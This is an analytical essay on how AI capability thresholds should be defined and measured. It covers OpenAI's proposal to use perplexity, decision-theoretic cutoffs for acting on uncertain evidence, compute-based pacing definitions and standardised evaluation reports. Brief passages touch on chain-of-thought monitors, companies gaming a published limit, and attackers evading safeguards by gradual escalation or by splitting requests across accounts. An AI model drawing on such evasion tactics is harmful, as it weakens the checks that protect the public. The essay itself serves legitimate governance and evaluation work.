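OpenAI set out its general position on 21 September 2026 in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. Much of it concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of developing their successors. Business Today quotes the company's claim that standards can create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence" and agreed baselines for the rigour of safeguards. A shared definition of good evidence is less ambitious than a shared definition of danger, because it lets each government decide which result should stop a release.

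According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026), a report in the Greek technology press, OpenAI wants a common technical basis for measuring capabilities, assessing risks and judging whether safeguards are adequate. It also proposes shared measurements of progress toward self-improvement, rules on human oversight that would trigger an immediate review, and common procedures for classifying and reporting incidents. The existing network of national AI safety institutes would help develop the standards, and each government would decide whether and how to write them into law. OpenAI says it does not intend them as a system of licensing, model approval or compulsory review before release.

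Governments may find voluntary standards easier to accept, but making them voluntary weakens the argument from competition, because a company in a country that adopts the standards may still have rivals in one that does not. Governments could also adopt different parts of the standards and recreate some of the differences that OpenAI wants to remove.

OpenAI has also helped found the Appia Foundation, which the Linux Foundation hosts. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, Appia will write open specifications that turn international standards into criteria a third party can check, with evidence that different organisations can reuse. Reusable evidence would especially help auditors who get only a few days with a model. But a company that helps write the criteria may influence them in its own favour, so a shared definition prevents self-serving choices only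 if no single company controls the drafting.

### Perplexity as a common measure

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a specific measure on 22 November 2026 in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Language models process text in units called tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and they learn during pretraining to predict the next one. Perplexity shows how well a model does this on a given text, and a lower figure means better predictions:

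perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, and p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, given the tokens before it. Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.83, and its natural logarithm is about 1.04. In *Perplexity as branching factor; as Shannon diversity index*, brenocon gives the usual interpretation that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens at each step.

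Pachocki published the logarithm of perplexity for OpenAI's models on text held out from training. The table also gives the typical probability of the correct token implied by each figure, assuming natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive use of step-by-step reasoning |
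| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (not yet reached) | About 50% | Further "transformative capabilities", of unknown kind |

In Pachocki's simplified account of AI development, a company first trains a predictor, then uses prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to elicit abilities it already has. Ordinary benchmarks become less useful as models improve, and tests designed for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely too easy by the time of GPT-4. But he expects perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, to stay informative. If he is right, better prediction would explain why many different signs of AI capabilities appear, as the splitting of lineages does for species in de Queiroz's account.

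The published figures are only weak evidence for that. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, asks in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* how much of the correlation comes from everything improving over time. The figures cover a short chronological series of models from one company, so we can't use them to separate the effect of perplexity from the effects of better post-training or other improvements from the same years.

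### Comparing companies' scores

Companies divide text into tokens differently, and this changes the score. Suppose a second model gives the text in the example the same overall probability, 1/64, but divides it into two long tokens instead of four short ones. Its perplexity is the square root of 64, or 8, which is higher than the first model's even though both predicted the text equally well. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* compared 19 models from five families and found that differences in tokenisation could shift perplexity by up to 21.6 percent. By OpenAI's figures, perplexity fell by only about a fifth between GPT-3.5 and the model that began producing notable mathematics. The comparison is rough because the two datasets differ, but scores not corrected for tokenisation could rank companies in the wrong order.

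A simple fix is to divide by the length of the text in bytes, which doesn't depend on the tokens. Both models in the example need 6 bits to encode the text, so if it is 12 bytes long, both score 0.5 bits per byte. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, has suggested that companies may need to report this figure. In the reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, Suleyman also reports that Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on OpenAI's dataset, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two scores are directly comparable because Microsoft uses the same tokeniser and had OpenAI's permission to use the dataset, though Suleyman calls that access a special case.

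The choice of text is a harder problem. Pachocki reports perplexity on OpenAI's internal codebase because his colleagues rely on it most, and he concedes that companies use different evaluation data and train on different mixtures. A company that trains heavily on code may do well on such a test without having a better model overall. Rivals could also reasonably ask whether OpenAI's models have an advantage in predicting OpenAI's code. It would help if an independent body held several shared datasets, but its members would still have to agree on which kinds of text matter.

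### What perplexity misses

Models can do far more when they reason in writing before answering, but Pachocki acknowledges that this reasoning doesn't lower their perplexity. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from reasoning and other work after pretraining. A limit based only on perplexity would have treated the two models almost alike.

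Defenders can answer that the limit should apply to what a model might be able to do after later training. According to Pachocki, GPT-4 could already make good use of step-by-step reasoning, and that ability led OpenAI to develop its later reasoning models. This is a good reason to be cautious about a strong base model before anyone knows what further training could add, but it doesn't help a company decide whether a finished product would assist a novice in the laboratory.

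A general measure may also fail to track a specific danger. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity does not correspond directly to any task people care about, and that nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which score. The same uncertainty applies to the next models. If a developer removed most virology papers from a model's training data, the model might become much less useful to someone making a weapon, while its perplexity on computer code hardly changed.

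Some researchers doubt perplexity even as a measure of general quality. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proves that if a compact model of the standard type predicts at least one sequence accurately and confidently, there must be another sequence on which it has very low perplexity but predicts wrongly. The proof alone doesn't show that such sequences are common in ordinary text, but it gives evaluators a reason to check perplexity against other tests, as OpenAI's proposals also require.

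### Limits without a number

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and stay within them until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Eight days later, Altman and Brockman turned this proposal into two principles. The first is that developers should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and loosen the limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each capability threshold. Altman and Brockman call perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ" and want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor the models.

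OpenAI has therefore proposed a measure and a form of rule, but no threshold. Constantin (2026) observes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Pachocki's milestone is just as undefined. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that Altman has suggested perplexity could further the standards companies promised in the White House Accord of 29 September. That accord is not legally enforceable.

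Choosing a perplexity limit will be difficult even if every company wants one. Language is never fully predictable, so perplexity has a floor, and nobody knows where it is. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in perplexity to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach that floor. Evenly spaced limits might therefore allow larger and larger jumps in capability.

Cotra welcomed OpenAI's figures and called perplexity a natural metric for setting limits. A METR colleague, also speaking personally, was unsure perplexity was the right metric but thought it was much better than training compute, because companies now gain a lot by using the same compute more efficiently.

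Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants common rules. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) warns that commercial incentives can make AI's risks more acute, and NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports his suggestion that governments grant limited antitrust exemptions so that competitors can cooperate on safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on the same day as Altman and Brockman's essay, outlines principles for legislation. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a qualified agency would set capability thresholds, and regulators could block models that exceeded them without matching improvements in safety. Amodei gives no values either, but his plan would still prevent companies from choosing their own definitions, without requiring everyone to adopt perplexity.

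Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than rely on capability thresholds. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) supports giving governments the power to block models, but thinks contested judgements are unavoidable given the present state of risk assessment. A cap on computing power would limit the speed of research, but it would not identify which models are dangerous.

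### Optimising against a published measure

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that companies long used to compare their models, shows how a shared test can lose its value. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit and said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. According to The Decoder and the research group Epoch AI, the auditors found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. They also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 percent had tests that rejected correct solutions.

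Both faults can arise without anyone cheating. Developers collect training data from the internet and can easily pick up public problems and their solutions by accident. The faulty tests mattered less when models failed most of the sound problems too. As models improved, differences in their scores depended more on the faulty problems, which a model might pass only by remembering the expected answer.

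Companies want high scores on benchmarks, but a perplexity limit would give them a reason to make a model look worse at prediction than it is. Lambert notes in *Perplexity of a probability distribution* that changing the vocabulary size is enough to change a perplexity score. Measuring in bits per byte would block that method. But a company could also train a model to just short of the limit and then spend its money on reasoning and other later training. The gap in ability between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 suggests how much it might gain. To prevent this, the limit would have to include tests of the finished model, which have the usual problems of elicitation and validity.

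Evaluators can keep test material private and replace it regularly, but this makes it harder for outsiders to check the results, as Cotra wants them to. An independent body could reduce this conflict by holding the material itself and publishing its methods and scores. At present, OpenAI controls its own private perplexity dataset, even though the limit would bind the company.

Separate definitions would not solve the problem of gaming. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says he doesn't know how anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game. A company that writes its own definition could game it even more easily. However, a flaw in a common measure would mislead every company and regulator that relied on it. Running a second, different test might alert them to the flaw if the two results disagreed.

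## The case for a definition for each purpose

People can reasonably respond to the same test result in different ways because their mistakes have different consequences. An institute that wrongly treats a model as dangerous may waste a few weeks on extra tests, while a court that makes the same mistake punishes a company that did nothing wrong. A shared definition that also fixes a single point at which everyone must act is unlikely to suit them both.

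### When to act on uncertain evidence

Suppose that after testing a model, an evaluator puts the probability that it has some dangerous capability at p. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm (a false positive) and C_FN the cost of a miss (a false negative). These costs count only what a mistake adds, so a correct decision costs nothing. Someone who acts, for instance by restricting the model, is wrong with probability 1 − p and has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP. Someone who does nothing has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Acting is at least as good as doing nothing when

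p × C_FN ≥ (1 − p) × C_FP

and solving for p gives the rule

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The cutoff depends only on the ratio of the harm from a miss to the harm from a false alarm. If that ratio is r, the cutoff is 1/(1 + r).

The three users in this example have invented losses for each kind of error. An institute that runs an early-warning system decides only whether to look more closely, so a false alarm does little harm compared with a miss. A company that wrongly restricts a release loses customers and hinders legitimate researchers, which is more serious than the institute's false alarm but still better than helping an attacker. For a regulator seeking a legal penalty, a false alarm is worse than a miss, because courts usually treat punishing the innocent as worse than letting an offender go. The last two columns of the table show what each user loses, on average, by using a common cutoff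 of 0.5 instead of its own.

| User | False alarm | Miss | Own cutoff | Loss at p = 0.3 | Loss at p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 1 | 19 | 0.05 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Release restriction | 1 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Legal penalty | 9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 3.0 |

When p is 0.3, nobody acts under the common cutoff. The regulator is right to wait, but the institute has an expected loss of 0.3 × 19, or 5.7, when acting would have reduced it to 0.7. The company's expected loss is 1.2 instead of 0.7. When p is 0.6, all three act. The institute and the company are right to act, but the regulator has an expected loss of 0.4 × 9, or 3.6, when waiting would have reduced it to 0.6.

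A different common cutoff only changes which user bears the loss. At a cutoff of 0.2, the company would always decide correctly, but the regulator would seek a penalty when p is 0.3, with an expected loss of 6.3 compared with 0.3 if it didn't. No one can find the best compromise by adding up the losses, because each user measures them in its own units.

Nobody knows these losses precisely, but rough estimates are often enough. If a miss is between 10 and 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff lies between about 0.01 and 0.09, far below 0.5. A more serious limitation is that the rule assumes acting prevents the harm. If attackers could get half as much help from another model, restricting this one would prevent only half the harm. The company's loss from a miss would fall from 4 to 2, and its cutoff would rise from 0.20 to 0.33.

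### Rudner and Douglas on accepting a hypothesis

Philosophers of science call this problem inductive risk. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Richard Rudner (1953) argued that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In his example, people should demand much better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

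Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept hypotheses. They can report probabilities and leave the decisions to the people who have to act. On this view, an AI evaluator would report p, and each user would apply a separate cutoff. Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability is about that high.

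Heather Douglas (2000) raised a more practical difficulty in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*. Scientists risk errors with foreseeable consequences well before they announce a conclusion, for instance when they set a standard of statistical significance or describe what they observed. In research on whether dioxins cause cancer, one of her cases, experts who examined the same slides of rat livers at different times disagreed about how many showed tumours. An expert who counts doubtful slides as cancerous will miss fewer cancers but raise more false alarms.

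AI evaluators have to make similar choices. Suppose that 100 novices write laboratory plans with a model's help, and that graders find 10 plans clearly workable, 70 clearly unworkable and 20 doubtful. The success rate is 10 percent if the doubtful plans count as failures and 30 percent if they count as successes. An early-warning team has reason to count them as successes, whereas a regulator who has to prove a case has reason to count them as failures. A regulator who used the team's figure of 30 percent would also be accepting its tolerance for false alarms, and could correct for this only by finding out how the graders had treated the doubtful plans. If the graders reported all three counts, each user could decide how to treat those plans. Some other choices are harder to undo, such as how long to test and when to stop looking for better prompts.

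### When thresholds are not enough

The argument from costs supports several thresholds but not several constructs. In the table, p is the probability of the same thing for all three users. They agree about what the capability is and how likely the model is to have it, and disagree only about when to act. On Douglas's argument, they may also want different grading rules, but these would still be rules for measuring the same capability.

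An argument for several constructs has to show that users want to know about different things. As with species, the test is whether two fully informed users would still disagree, here about how to rank models by danger. Users who would rank the models in the same order can share a scale and act at different points on it, but no choice of cutoffs will reconcile users who would put the same two models in opposite orders. Kitcher and Dupré argued that different legitimate interests can call for different groupings of organisms, and three differences between the users of AI evaluations could similarly call for different constructs. The figures that follow are invented to show how.

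Some users want to know about the bare model and others about the product with its safeguards. Suppose model A gives an attacker useful help in 80 out of 100 attempts without safeguards, and its safeguards let through 5 percent of that help. As a product, it helps in 4 attempts out of 100. Model B helps in only 10, but its developer has added no safeguards, so the product also helps in 10. A security team worried about theft of the models should worry more about A, because a thief can run it without the safeguards, while a regulator concerned about ordinary customers should worry more about B.

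Companies already distinguish between what a model can do and how safely it responds to users. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Google's documentation for its Gemini models assesses content safety and advanced capabilities separately. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that Anthropic published advice in November 2026 saying safety evaluations should measure whether a model's responses make harm more or less likely, and not simply what the model can do. Anthropic also recommends checking how often a model refuses harmless requests and testing longer conversations, because people often obtain harmful information by escalating gradually. This is sensible advice for assessing a product, but it would be bad advice for assessing what a thief could do with a stolen model, since the thief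 wouldn't have to coax it past its refusals.

The two questions can also require incompatible test conditions. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that people testing a system may need unrestricted access and generous rate limits. The controls on a company's wider platform should catch an attacker who divides a harmful project into innocent-looking parts and sends them from several accounts. An auditor testing those controls has to look like any other customer, because special treatment would spoil the test.

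Users of a definition also worry about different people. Suppose model A raises a novice's chance of completing a dangerous task from 1 percent to 5 percent, and an expert's from 60 percent to 62. Model B raises the novice's chance from 1 percent to 2, and the expert's from 60 percent to 75. A legislator who fears lone attackers would rank A as more dangerous, while an institute studying well-staffed weapons programmes would choose B. A safeguards team that gave full access only to verified professionals would be taking a fairly good precaution with A, but with B it would be admitting the people the model helps most. In principle, someone could combine both groups in one estimate of expected harm by counting how many people in each might try and how much damage they could do, but developers don't have reliable figures for how many would try.

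The remaining difference is the baseline for measuring uplift. Suppose novices complete a task 5 percent of the time with the internet tools of 2023, 15 percent with the best models now available to the public, and 18 percent with a new model. The new model's uplift is 13 percentage points over the 2023 tools but 3 over today's public models. A government institute tracking progress needs the first figure, because it can't follow a trend if the baseline keeps moving. A company deciding whether to release the model can reasonably use the second, since withholding it wouldn't take away the help that people can already get elsewhere.

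But the moving baseline would mislead a legislator. If companies release five models in turn and each raises the success rate by 3 points, no release looks important, although together they raise it by 15 points. Each company can also count its rivals' models as part of the baseline, so all of them can find their own contribution negligible. A fixed baseline has the opposite fault, because it may lead a company to withhold a model that adds almost nothing. That would hurt legitimate users and bring little benefit to anyone else.

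These examples show that rankings can reverse, but not how often. If the models that help novices the most are nearly always the ones that help experts the most, users can usually treat the two constructs as one. The case for separate definitions is stronger for safeguards, because developers can add or remove them without changing what the underlying model can do.

### A definition made for slowing AI research

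Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, explicitly build a definition around one purpose. They want to slow AI progress by limiting the computing power that companies use to improve their models, through legislation or voluntary commitments. This requires an agreed way to tell which work counts towards the limit. Their definition classifies what companies do, not what models can do, so it uses "capabilities" in yet another sense.

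They set three requirements. Cutting the computing power spent on the listed activities should substantially slow progress. This should remain true even if companies change or redescribe their work to avoid the label. And reasonable experts should largely agree on how to classify an activity, even if they disagree about how much it improves models.

Westover and Sheffield point out that classifying everything an AI company does as a capabilities activity would meet all three. They prefer a narrower definition because it would let companies use the rest of their computing power for safety, and because serving outside customers spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do. Where the boundary is uncertain, they would rather include harmless work than leave out work that speeds up progress.

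This preference follows the rule derived above, and the way companies respond to a definition is another reason for it. A false alarm restricts a project that would have done no harm. A miss lets one project through, and companies can then learn which descriptions avoid the label and move more of their work under them, so misses tend to multiply. The harm from false alarms also grows, though, because companies will have less reason to do safety research if much of it counts towards the limit.

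Dean and Larsen (2026), Lifland's colleagues at the AI Futures Project, make a closely related proposal with a vaguer boundary in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Companies would log all their computing work, classify it, and publish the totals for an outside auditor to verify. In their illustration, the share spent on improving capabilities falls from 66 to 20 percent, while serving customers takes 51 percent. They count any work that improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety, but concede that a crisp definition is hard to give. They don't think the exact boundary matters much, as long as companies can't use the excluded internal computing power to make large capability gains. Two definitions might therefore classify many small experiments differently and both be good enough.

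A definition of this kind could badly mislead people who use it for other purposes. Westover and Sheffield treat work that needs little computing power as negligible, which makes sense when the aim is to limit computing power. But a company could train an existing model on a small set of virology papers at very little expense. This would hardly count for pacing, but it might be the most important development of the year for a company deciding whether the model was safe to release. An institute tracking progress would also want to know about a new prompting method that needed little computing power and made every model better. And a charity that used the totals to compare how much companies invest in safety would underestimate every company's investment, because the definition counts work that improves both safety and capabilities as capabilities work.

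A law can use a definition that deliberately includes harmless work and still require the regulator to be 90 percent sure, as in the table, before imposing a penalty. The regulator must be sure that the company broke the rule, not that its work was dangerous. In the same way, a court can be certain that a driver broke the speed limit even if the road was empty and nobody was in danger. This works only if companies can tell in advance which activities the rule covers.

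### Definitions for researchers, regulators and auditors

Matthijs Maas gives a more general reason to ask about purpose first. His *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, which reviews 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, distinguishes three purposes for definitions. People who build AI use them to agree on what belongs to their field and what they are trying to make, so they often define AI by how it works or how they expect to develop it. People who study AI's effects on society need definitions that refer to those effects or to particular risks. Regulators need a target that a law can name, and Maas thinks that in practice they usually do better with effects or capabilities than with technical descriptions.

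He doesn't match each purpose to exactly one kind of definition. A narrow law about a specific technology might use a technical description, for example. He also cites Krafft and colleagues, who found that AI researchers tend to favour definitions based on technical function, while policymakers tend to favour comparisons with human performance. This is evidence that the two groups have different habits, but showing that they need different definitions would also require identifying decisions that one group would get wrong by using the other's.

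Legal definitions, unlike research definitions, determine whom a law covers and what an agency may do. Courts in many countries read legal terms according to their ordinary meaning, so a legislator can't assume that a judge will understand "frontier AI" as specialists do. Legislators also tend to regulate something they can measure in place of the thing they care about. The measurable substitute may turn out to be wrong or stop tracking the law's goal, which Maas calls "governance misspecification". In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", with an initial threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers improved so quickly that officials had to update the threshold six times within a decade, and the controls still became less and less effective.

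Deciding which companies to audit raises the same problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* covers general-purpose models and systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum uses a similar twelve-month comparison, but only for models. This kind of definition is based on what AI can do rather than what went into making it. Oddly, it would also cover very few systems if progress slowed, because last year's best score would be close to this year's.

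Regulators more often use computing power, revenue or spending, partly because a company can then predict whether the rule will apply to it. These measures can go out of date, though. Early rules were based on the computing power used in pretraining, but reinforcement learning and the computing power a model uses while answering have since become more important.

An audit trigger resembles an early warning, since it only selects companies for closer examination, but its false alarms do more harm. A small company might abandon a product because it couldn't afford the audit, and if demand for audits grows too fast, auditors may rush and do poor work. The harm from a false alarm therefore depends partly on how many other companies need audits, and the best cutoff may fall as more qualified auditors become available.

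*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that a regulator might use several triggers, any one of which would be enough to select a company. One could depend on general ability and others on specific dangers, to catch specialised systems that general benchmarks miss. Adding triggers reduces misses but increases false alarms. If three independent triggers each wrongly selected 5 percent of harmless companies, together they would select about 14 percent (1 − 0.95³). The paper suggests that technically knowledgeable regulators could correct false alarms by granting quick exemptions, although it expects some errors to remain. It also recommends making any legal threshold easy to change, which makes the rule less predictable for the companies it covers.

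### Purpose or convenience

If each user may choose a definition, critics can fairly ask what stops a company from choosing one that lets it release its model. A company that dislikes a test result can also always say that the test was designed for somebody else's purpose.

Part of the answer is whose costs the definition counts. In the earlier example, a company weighing a release had a false-alarm cost of 1 and a miss cost of 4, which gave a cutoff of 0.20. Suppose that outsiders would suffer three-quarters of the harm from a miss, and that the company ignores their share. Its miss cost falls to 1 and its cutoff rises to 0.50. The company is still making the same decision about the same model, so its purpose doesn't justify the higher cutoff, which comes only from ignoring other people's losses. A regulator's cutoff of 0.90, by contrast, would still be defensible after counting everyone's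 costs, because wrongful punishment harms people other than the regulator.

As another check, a company can write down its purpose, baseline and cutoff before testing, so that it can't choose them to fit the result. If it later has a good reason to change them, such as a faulty test, it should apply the change to its earlier models and say which verdicts would have been different.

It also matters whether a company follows its definition when doing so is inconvenient. A company that measures uplift against rival models can say it wants to know what its own release adds. Suppose those rivals then withdraw their models for safety reasons. Attackers now have worse alternatives, so the same model adds more. A company that cared about what its release added would become more cautious. If it switched to a different baseline instead, it was probably looking for a low number all along.

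A user who wants a separate definition should also be able to name a decision that would go wrong under the existing one, much as Sober asked Kitcher to show that biologists actually used a second concept of species. The safeguards team can do this, since a test of the bare model doesn't show whether a filter works. A company that says only that a shared test is "not relevant to our context" has not yet named such a decision.

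Westover and Sheffield deserve the same scrutiny, because a broad definition suits their aim of slowing AI development. But they state their aims before classifying anything, and they reject the broadest definition even though it would meet all their requirements. They also say their definition will have failed if companies sharply cut the listed activities and progress continues at the same rate.

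Outsiders can check how a definition is applied more easily than they can check motives. Dean and Larsen want each company to publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that it classified as not improving capabilities. The projects would be chosen at random, with those that used more computing power more likely to be picked, so a company that had relabelled its main research would probably have to describe some of it. *Frontier AI Auditing* would let auditors set their own metrics and criteria instead of only confirming results on the ones a company had selected.

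None of these checks can show whether a company has chosen the right purpose. A company may honestly and carefully assess how much risk its next release adds, yet never ask how much risk it and its rivals have created together. People outside the company bear most of that risk, so they have good reason to want a say in which question it answers.

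## The case for common measurements with separate thresholds

A middle position is for companies, government institutes and auditors to share tests where they can and report the results in the same way, while each states its own threshold. A regulator could then use a company's data without accepting its tolerance for missed dangers. Outsiders could also answer their own questions about a model if companies published measurements detailed enough to reuse. This differs from de Queiroz's proposal that biologists share one concept of species and treat the rival definitions as evidence for it, because people could keep different concepts of a dangerous capability while sharing the evidence.

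### Cooperation without agreement

*Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) describes this kind of cooperation in the early years of Berkeley's Museum of Vertebrate Zoology. Joseph Grinnell, the museum's first director, wanted evidence about how changing environments drive evolution. Annie Alexander, who paid for the museum and collected specimens for it, wanted a record of Californian wildlife before it disappeared. Trappers supplied animals for money, and university administrators hoped the museum would raise the university's standing.

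These people did not have to agree on why a specimen mattered. Grinnell gave collectors exact instructions for preserving specimens and recording where and when they caught each animal. A trapper who followed the instructions got paid, Alexander got her record, and Grinnell got data he could relate to climate and habitat. Star and Griesemer called such specimens boundary objects, which several groups use in their own ways but which stay stable enough for all of them to work with. Maps of California were another example. Collectors marked theirs with trails and campsites, while biologists filled the same outline with ecological zones.

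The groups did have to agree on a method, and it was mostly Grinnell's. Another buyer might have accepted a skin with no record of its origin, but it was nearly useless to Grinnell, so collectors did the extra work of recording origins for him. AI evaluators who share data will also have to record details that only some users need, such as the number of doubtful laboratory plans in the earlier example.

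### Six measures of unemployment from one survey

The US government surveys households about work every month and publishes six measures of unemployment and underemployment from the answers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table A-15. Alternative measures of labor underutilization* (2026) gives these seasonally adjusted figures:

| Measure | Who counts | May 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-1 | People unemployed for 15 weeks or longer | 1.5% | 1.8% |
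| U-2 | People who lost a job or finished a temporary one | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| U-3 (official rate) | All unemployed people | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| U-4 | U-3 plus discouraged workers | 4.5% | 4.6% |
| U-5 | U-4 plus everyone else marginally attached to the labour force | 5.1% | 5.3% |
| U-6 | U-5 plus part-time workers who want full-time work | 7.8% | 8.1% |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' official unemployment rate includes people without a job who are available for work and have actively looked for it in the past four weeks, along with people waiting for recall from a temporary layoff. Marginally attached people want a job and are available, but last looked between four weeks and a year ago. Discouraged workers are marginally attached people who stopped looking because of the state of the job market.

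An economist interested in long spells without work can use U-1, and one interested in people who want more hours can use U-6. Neither has to run a new survey or persuade the other to change definitions. Each can also decide how high the rate must be before recommending a new policy.

The measures can move differently even though they come from the same interviews. Suppose a labour force of 1,000 people includes 43 who are unemployed, and another 10 people outside it are marginally attached. U-3 is 43/1,000, or 4.3 percent. If three of the unemployed stop looking but still want work, they become marginally attached, and U-3 falls to 40/997, or 4.0 percent, although nobody has found a job. U-5 stays at 53/1,010 because it counts both groups.

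Something like this may have happened in November 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026) reports that the official rate fell to its lowest level since January 2025 while 178,000 people left the workforce. The official rate doesn't show how many of them still wanted a job, but anyone can check the other measures.

### Cataloguing definitions

Psychologists have no official list of measures for working memory, the ability to hold information in mind briefly and use it, as people do with a login code. According to the Psychonomic Society's *#whatWM?*, the psychologist Nelson Cowan surveyed nine definitions because researchers were confusing one another by using different ones. The philosopher Javier Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Working Memory Is as Working Memory Does*, argues that no single brain mechanism underlies all the tasks psychologists use to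 study it. A researcher who studies only how people put letters in alphabetical order may find a stable pattern of brain activity, but has little reason to expect the same pattern when someone thinks through a recipe. Practising one working-memory task also seems to do little to improve performance on others.

Gomez-Lavin has proposed cataloguing the operational definitions in a large number of research papers. *Dirty concepts in AI alignment discourses* (2023), a discussion of one of his talks, recounts his complaint that authors often describe working memory broadly in their introductions and then measure something much narrower. He wants researchers to keep track of which meaning each study used, rather than impose one definition or abandon the term.

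The post suggests doing the same for terms in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Its main example is "agency", which researchers borrow from reinforcement learning, biology and the philosophy of mind, often without saying which sense they mean. *Dirty concepts in AI alignment discourses* also lists deception, planning and knowledge, and a commenter adds "capabilities". Another commenter recommends using more words, so that each paper states which implications of a term it depends on.

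A catalogue entry for biological uplift could name the participants, their task, the comparison group and what counted as success. For the two studies that Musheno discusses, one entry would list success as "feasible written protocol" and the other as "completed laboratory steps". A reader who saw the entries side by side would be less likely to think the results contradict each other. But a catalogue doesn't make researchers run the same test, and it can include only the details they disclose.

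### Reporting a test so that others can use it

AI companies often leave out those details. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for the reports that companies publish with new models. The researchers developed it in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version covers benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities and includes preliminary guidance on trials with human participants.

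A company following STREAM states which threat a test concerns and gives an example question and answer. It reports the number of questions, how graders marked the answers and how often they agreed. It also identifies the exact model, describes the elicitation and lists the safeguards that were active. The results include a measure of uncertainty and a human baseline, or a reason for not having one. The company then explains what it concluded, what evidence would have changed that conclusion, how long it had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone involved notably disagreed.

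STREAM also requires companies to state which results, if any, would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. Companies still set these thresholds themselves, so the thresholds are disclosed but can differ between companies.

A reader could use such a report to check whether a different threshold would change the conclusion. Suppose a model answers 60 percent of a test's questions correctly and experts average 50 percent. With 50 questions, the 95 percent confidence interval for the model's score is about 46 to 74 percent, so the model may be no better than the experts. With 500 questions, the interval is about 56 to 64 percent. Both intervals treat the questions as a random sample and the experts' average as exact. An institute that looks more closely whenever a model might match experts would do so in both cases, while a regulator that needs strong evidence could act only in the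 second. If the company published only the 60 percent score, neither could tell which case applied.

Readers could also tell whether a low score might be due to refusals, and whether the company had changed a familiar test. For its o3 model, OpenAI converted a multiple-choice benchmark of laboratory protocols to open-ended questions. As McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge, this can make a test more valuable. But a model can get some multiple-choice questions right by guessing, so anyone who compared the new scores with the old ones might underestimate how much models had improved.

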